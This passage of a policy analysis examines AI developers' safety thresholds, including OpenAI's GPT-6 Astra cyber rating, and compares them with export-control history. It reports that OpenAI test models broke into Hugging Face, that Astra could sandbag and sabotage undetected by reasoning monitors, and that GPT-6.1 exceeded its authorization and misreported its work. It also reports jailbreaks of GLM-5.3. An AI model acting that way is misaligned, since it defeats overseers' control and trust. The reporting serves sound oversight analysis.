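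In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for cyberattacks, again as a precaution. It was the company's first model with that rating. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of skipping one of the safeguards the rating required. OpenAI's framework calls for protection against misalignment, meaning harmful behavior that nobody asked for, before the company rolls out a model with this rating to all its staff.

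OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also work for long periods without human direction. The text mentions that ability beside the requirement, when explaining the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had listed the requirement with the word "probably", so a careful reader had found it unclear before any dispute. OpenAI may have intended this meaning from the start, but it settled the question in its own favor when a model was ready for release.

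### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter isolation, better protection for the model's weights, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt risky actions. The company also paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

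The definition of Critical had hardly changed since April 2025. OpenAI repeated it almost word for word in August and again on September 1, when it announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the threshold. It published several results as evidence:

- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent serious flaws in V8, a browser component that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
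- In trials led by experts, Astra built an attack that took effect when a browser opened a web file, broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer.
- It combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These results cover only a few products, while the definition requires success against many. OpenAI either had more evidence than it published or interpreted its threshold strictly, and neither suggests that it was trying to avoid the rating.

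OpenAI's record on the promised halt is less clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said that the Astra results and the breach of Hugging Face by other OpenAI models had "added urgency" to its work on safeguards. Here urgency was a reason to slow down. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. But it continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls and restarted a large run on August 28, four days before it formally rated Astra as Critical.

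If the duty to halt began when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, OpenAI stopped less work than it had promised. It had nothing left to halt if the duty began with the formal rating, because it had already chosen its safeguards by then. The framework gives some support to the later date, because it ties the halt to the threshold and requires only extra safeguards when a model is forecast to reach it. But under that reading, a company can avoid the halt by finishing its safeguards before it announces the rating.

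OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On August 18 it was still rewriting the framework, and its announcements of September 1 and 3 don't mention a finished version. The announcements list the safeguards OpenAI applied to Astra, but outsiders had no written Critical standard to compare them with.

Those safeguards were substantial. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915^10), but would still face other safeguards, including classifiers and account monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires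 about 20 percent extra computing.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to access. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and placed tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the targets in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

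OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The public could use the model for most purposes, but OpenAI initially limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities.

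OpenAI disclosed a weakness in monitoring, one of the safeguards it was relying on. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the monitors missed. OpenAI stressed that Astra violated restrictions less often than Sol overall. But monitoring is meant for cases where a model's training fails, and evasion would do the most damage in those cases.

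### Mythos 5 stays below a threshold, GPT-6.1 Astra stays off the market

In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in biological and chemical weapons, but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons of these kinds.

Both findings can be true, because a model might save an expert team months of work without enabling it to make a new kind of weapon. It is hard to decide how much help a model can give before it crosses the threshold, and outsiders can rarely test a version without safeguards. OpenAI had tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out the higher level. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, a conclusion that requires more confidence in the tests. It still offered the model only to selected organizations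 because of the model's hacking skills, until the government's order briefly cut off all access.

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on a difficult task, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

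OpenAI had not published a score that GPT-6.1 needed to reach, but the decision fits the framework, which lists following instructions reliably as one way to show that a model will not cause severe harm on its own. A model can therefore fail at two points under the framework. Its abilities may be high enough to require safeguards, and its behavior may then be too unreliable for those safeguards to suffice.

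Accounts differ on how final the decision was. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls it a delay, while Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, says OpenAI scrapped the planned October release. NPR also notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the previous week. The timing helped OpenAI's reputation, and the company already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Both made restraint easier, but OpenAI still gave up a planned release.

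Release decisions also come too late to address some dangers. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes protections at three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

### Where the promises bent and where they held

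| Case | What the developer did | Result for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Dropped persuasion and the "medium" ceiling; added the clause on rivals | Requirements lowered |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Narrowed ASL-3 security, then applied ASL-3 as a precaution | Requirement lowered, then met with added safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated it as High in biology without proof | Met with added safeguards |
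| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Treated it as High in cyber; said one listed safeguard did not apply | Met with added safeguards, but one requirement reinterpreted |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause | Requirement lowered |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Found significant help for well-resourced actors, but not CB-2 | Judged not crossed; no sign that the definition changed |
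| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Rated it Critical, paused some work and restricted cyber access | Met with added safeguards, but the halt interpreted narrowly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Held it back over its behavior | Enforced by not releasing |

The companies mostly lowered requirements by revising their policies, and added safeguards when they had a particular model to release. A revised policy attracts less attention than a dangerous product, and a company can present the new version as clearer or more realistic. With a model such as Astra, staff had test results, and a serious failure would have been hard to blame on anyone else.

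The table can't show how often developers comply, because outsiders usually learn that a model has crossed a threshold only when the company says so. A developer that wrongly judged a dangerous model to be just below its threshold might leave no public trace. None of these cases involved a company keeping its main product off the market for months while a rival sold an equivalent. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their provisions on competitors for that situation, and their promises are weakest there.

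Jackson credits OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company should not be deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, by contrast, says AI companies should manage safety risks themselves. Under OpenAI's framework, the leaders who need revenue from a model can overrule the committee if it advises against release.

California law limits that freedom somewhat. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on that law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations in California and Europe. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. If courts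 treat only the new document as the framework that SB 53 requires, OpenAI could break a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework without violating SB 53.

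## How far do the older cases apply to AI models?

The history of computer controls helps show how a limit on AI models will hold up over time, but it is a poor guide to the consequences of setting that limit wrongly. Like computers in the past, models improve quickly, sell mostly to civilians and face foreign competitors. The consequences may differ because anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes, a developer can cut off access to a model it runs itself, and a rule about releasing a model affects Americans as well as foreigners. Nuclear and chemical controls have lasted for decades, but under conditions that AI models mostly lack.

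### What AI models share with computers

Export limits on computers had to rise because manufacturers kept selling faster machines to ordinary customers. AI developers now sell increasingly capable models in the same way, and cheap foreign substitutes are already on the market. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute compares the cost of one long attempt to break into a simulated company network. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the United States has bet on leading models and could be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

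Training compute also becomes outdated as a measure, much as MTOPS did. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines when international limits on AI computing would become unenforceable and concludes that efforts to find hidden data centers would fail first. Satellites can reliably spot a site that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that needs 30,000 H100s today would need only 10,000 about 13 months from now.

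Commercial pressure affects AI thresholds a little differently than it affected the older ones. The Commerce Department promotes exports as well as controlling them, and it raised the computer limit in 2002 based on an industry forecast. The NSA, which sets the threshold for reviewing models, has no role in promoting trade. But the White House can overrule either agency, and developers who set their own thresholds also need revenue from the models they are judging.

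### Where the comparison breaks down

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 19 minutes. Ten H200 chips have enough memory to hold them.

Stolen nuclear designs were much harder to use than a model's weights are. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor to the uranium enrichment company Urenco. Pakistan still needed years, and parts from many foreign suppliers, to enrich uranium with them, so export officials had further chances to stop the program. Someone who has a model's weights needs only chips and electricity to use them, so a government that wrongly allows their publication has few ways to limit the damage.

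A mistake over API access is easier to correct than one over hardware or weights. An exporter could not switch off a computer in Shanghai after delivering it, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours. AISI notes that developers of closed models can also detect misuse, ban users and repair safeguards, but permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. After a withdrawal, users still know about the software flaws they found, and rivals still have the answers they collected for training. But a mistake over API access does less harm than a mistake over weights, which is a good reason to set a stricter threshold for publishing weights than for selling access.

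Unlike a computer's rating, which depended on its design, a model's ranking depends on who tests it and how. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, a Reuters report, covers tests by the security firm Irregular. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set. In another security firm's November test, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws planted in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A regulator could conclude from the first results that Chinese models are far behind and from the second that they have caught up.

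Two models with the same score can also pose different risks because their safeguards differ. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

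Finally, export controls assume that a company can treat foreign and domestic customers differently. Netscape did so with its browsers, but if the government delays a model's release, a hospital in Ohio has to wait too. Officials then have to weigh benefits at home as well as danger abroad, which makes drug approval a closer precedent in some ways. Congress lets regulators keep unapproved drugs off the American market, but it has passed no such law for AI models.

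Export or release rules also don't cover how developers and users contain their models, which Woodward and Rogoyski consider the source of much of the near-term risk.

### Controls that lasted

People write about computer and encryption controls partly because the limits moved so much. Controls that stay in place attract less attention, so a history of famous reversals will exaggerate how often thresholds fail. Nuclear, chemical and biological controls are a useful check on this bias.

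In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published a list of reactors, enrichment equipment and other items that members would export only under international inspection. Since then, the group's guidelines have also required a country that buys an enrichment plant to agree not to enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent. Below 20 percent, a bomb would need an impractically large mass of uranium, and no improvement in commercial products has changed this.

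The Nuclear Suppliers Group did make a large exception for India. Since 1992 its members had refused to supply most countries unless they accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it keeps its weapons facilities closed to inspectors. In 2005 President Bush promised India civilian nuclear trade, which required an exemption from the group. A first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement. American officials pressed for a quick decision because Congress had to approve the deal before its session ended, and members granted the exemption on September 6. In return, India opened its civilian facilities to inspection and repeated its pledge not to test nuclear weapons.

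The 2008 exemption for India left the list of controlled items unchanged. It was a waiver for one country, much like the presidential waivers that let American satellites go to China in the 1990s. It also raised the same worry about precedent as the exception for slow drones. China later sold Pakistan two more reactors, citing an agreement that predated its membership of the group. China might have done so anyway, but India's exemption made it harder for other members to object.

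Chemical controls have lasted even though many of the chemicals have large civilian markets. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks as well as mustard gas, and phosphorus trichloride is used to make pesticides as well as nerve agents. After Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, supplier countries formed the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate their export licensing. The group has kept adding chemicals to its list. In 2020 it added ingredients for the Novichok nerve agents, two years after one was used to poison a former Russian spy in England.

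The Australia Group also controls equipment for growing microbes. In 2002 it lowered the licensing threshold for fermenters from 100 liters to 20 because small vessels could also help a weapons program. Commercial progress did not force members to raise this limit again, whereas computer limits went up because ordinary products became faster.

These controls lasted for several reasons. The underlying physics and chemistry change slowly, and governments can count and inspect physical materials. Treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons give suppliers a shared purpose, and the main American chemical industry association supported the chemical weapons treaty. But the controls have not always worked. North Korea built nuclear weapons, and Syria used sarin near Damascus in 2013.

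Biological export controls are weakest when the controlled item can be made from published information. In 2002, researchers in New York built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and mail-order DNA. A Canadian team later did the same with horsepox, a relative of smallpox. A license requirement for shipping a virus cannot stop someone from downloading its sequence and ordering the DNA. Model weights can also be copied and downloaded, which makes them more like a genetic sequence than a controlled chemical such as thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor.

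The criticism that the evidence is selective is therefore partly right. The computer and encryption cases show how limits shift, but not how often they do. Controls can work despite a large civilian market, as those on chemicals show. Rapid improvement and disagreement among suppliers are more serious problems, and general-purpose AI models have both. A control on a narrow and plainly dangerous tool could last longer. China's draft export catalogue would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, so the two leading suppliers may be able to agree on controlling some such tools.

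### Can foreigners get a comparable model?

A good open-weight model easily passes the first of BIS's four tests of foreign availability, because buyers in almost any country can download it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot released K3's weights, so other companies can run the model themselves. Such models are also easy to supply in quantity because copies cost almost nothing, although users still need chips to run them.

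It is less clear whether the source is truly foreign. Some Chinese models may have learned from the answers of American ones, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests as a possible reason for K3's weakness at attacks. If that is right, restricting access to American models would also slow the development of foreign substitutes.

Most of the argument is about quality. In July 2026 UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran two main tests on K3. One was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the browser component V8 and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

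The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that K3 completed once in ten attempts. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The evaluators concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access and tells it to.

These results are preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the evaluators to a few tests, and K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent. The American models ran without their usual safeguards.

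K3 was therefore not a comparable substitute for the best American models in July. But according to Anthropic's tests, weaker models could also find the flaws and write the exploit code that came from the bypass behind the June order. Foreign availability was a good reason not to treat the bypass as an emergency, but it did little to justify releasing Mythos 5 without safeguards.

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its simulated networks. It found that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI made a similar comparison for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives an estimate by the firm Lyptus Research.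 Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give one from Epoch AI's cyber index. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the longest lag.

| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 | AISI |
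| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | 8 | Digital Watch |
| Open models in general | Length of cyber task a model can complete | 5.7 | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability, as estimated by NIST | 4 | The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 | Mantell and Stewart |

The two estimates of GLM-5.3's lag are closer than they look. Epoch counted back from late October to American models released in March and April, but GLM-5.3 was released in August. Counting from its release gives a lag of four to five months.

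AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3's performance suggests that this took less than five months, at least on one measure. The Straits Times reported that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview.

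### How much of the lead does a delay use up?

A lead of four to seven months is 122 to 213 days, at about 30.4 days per month. The last row of this table uses the longest review that the proposed American AI Security Act would allow.

| Delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days, the June suspension | 15 percent | 8 percent |
| 30 days, the longest review under the executive order | 25 percent | 14 percent |
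| 60 days, a review under the bill with its extension | 49 percent | 28 percent |

These shares measure time, not ability. Anthropic could keep developing its next model while Fable 5 was offline, and no open-weight model matched Mythos before Fable returned. If every American model comes out 30 days late, the tenth is still only 30 days behind schedule. The delay would grow only if developers needed revenue or feedback from one release to build the next.

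The lag is also a gap between release dates, so a 30-day delay to an American model shortens it by 30 days even if Chinese developers make no progress. Some of the lead that a review appears to use up is therefore commercial (sales start later) and has little to do with national security.

Security depends mainly on who can use the model while the public waits. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In June, by contrast, the government's order cut off access to Mythos 5 even for approved partners. They lost two weeks of preparation, or 7 to 11 percent of the lead, while foreign developers could continue working. A review that gives defenders early access could delay public access by the same 30 days and leave software safer.

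Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also delayed a model, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Testers later got past those controls easily, which shows that the usefulness of a delay depends on the work done during it.

### Five designs for a better threshold

Goodman and colleagues set a precedent for regular revision when they advised reviewing the computer limit at least once a year. A year is too long for hacking ability, because open models could acquire abilities in August that only the best closed models had in January. A review every three or four months would keep up better. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study ways to verify agreements on AI chips. They consider technical thresholds imperfect but feasible,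 and think governments should monitor and renegotiate them.

The computer limit also shows how regular revision can go wrong. Officials kept raising it, often without examining what the newly released machines could do for a foreign military, and never lowered it. The Australia Group set a better example in 2002, when it looked at what a smaller vessel could do for a weapons program and lowered the fermenter limit. Each review of an AI threshold should consider evidence for tightening it.

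Officials would have less of this work if closed models needed review only when they were more capable than the best open-weight model available. The satellite image tiers support this design, but the limit on images of Israel fell years behind the market it was meant to follow. The moving threshold in ECCN 4E091 had a different weakness, because it compared models only by training compute.

Governments would do better to compare models on several kinds of hacking test. A closed model should come off the control list only if an open one matches it on most of them. Otherwise, a single favorable test could remove controls on nearly every closed model.

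Nuclear controls are a reason not to use such a floor for everything. Suppliers kept reactors on their list when China sold more of them to Pakistan. For the most dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen, one reckless release should not determine what every other developer is allowed to do. The floor is easier to defend for closed models with working safeguards, because an attacker would probably choose the unguarded open model anyway.

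Written findings make a decision easier to challenge, though not necessarily better. GAO could show what was missing from the President's reports on computers because Congress had required those reports, but the increases went ahead anyway. Secretary Pompeo's 2019 justification met every legal requirement without settling whether there was an emergency. For AI models, a useful finding would state:

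- what the model can do that worries officials, and how they tested it;
- whether a model already available abroad can do the same;
- what the developer must change for the restriction to end.

In June officials could have issued a two-page version within days, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

Automatic expiry suits an emergency restriction best. The 0Y521 control on imagery software ended without anyone repealing it. A 14-day limit on the June order would have run out on June 26, the day Lutnick let approved institutions use Mythos 5 again. He would then have needed a new reason to keep Fable 5 offline for the last four days. The Huawei license, which BIS extended five times, shows why someone outside the issuing office should have to approve an extension.

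Expiry would be a mistake for a settled international list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group work by consensus, so if their controls needed regular renewal, a single member could end them by refusing. Something similar happened when the United States could not persuade the Wassenaar members to adopt the imagery software control. Expiry also doesn't work for a permission to publish weights, because the copies remain after the permission ends.

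The nuclear case best supports later independent review. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a large weapons program while passing routine inspections. Suppliers agreed on a list of dual-use nuclear goods the following year, and in 1997 the inspectors' agency approved a model agreement giving them wider access. The review led to better rules because the reviewers could see the facts directly.

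For AI models, a review after the fact also has to be fast. The State Department's inspectors published their report on the Gulf arms sales nearly 15 months after the emergency declaration, which is at least twice the estimated lead over open-weight models. By then, a restricted model might be weaker than one anybody could download. An inspector general with the necessary clearances could publish a first account within 60 days, covering what officials knew and whether they had tested the alternatives. A longer study could address the harder question of whether the restriction prevented any attacks.
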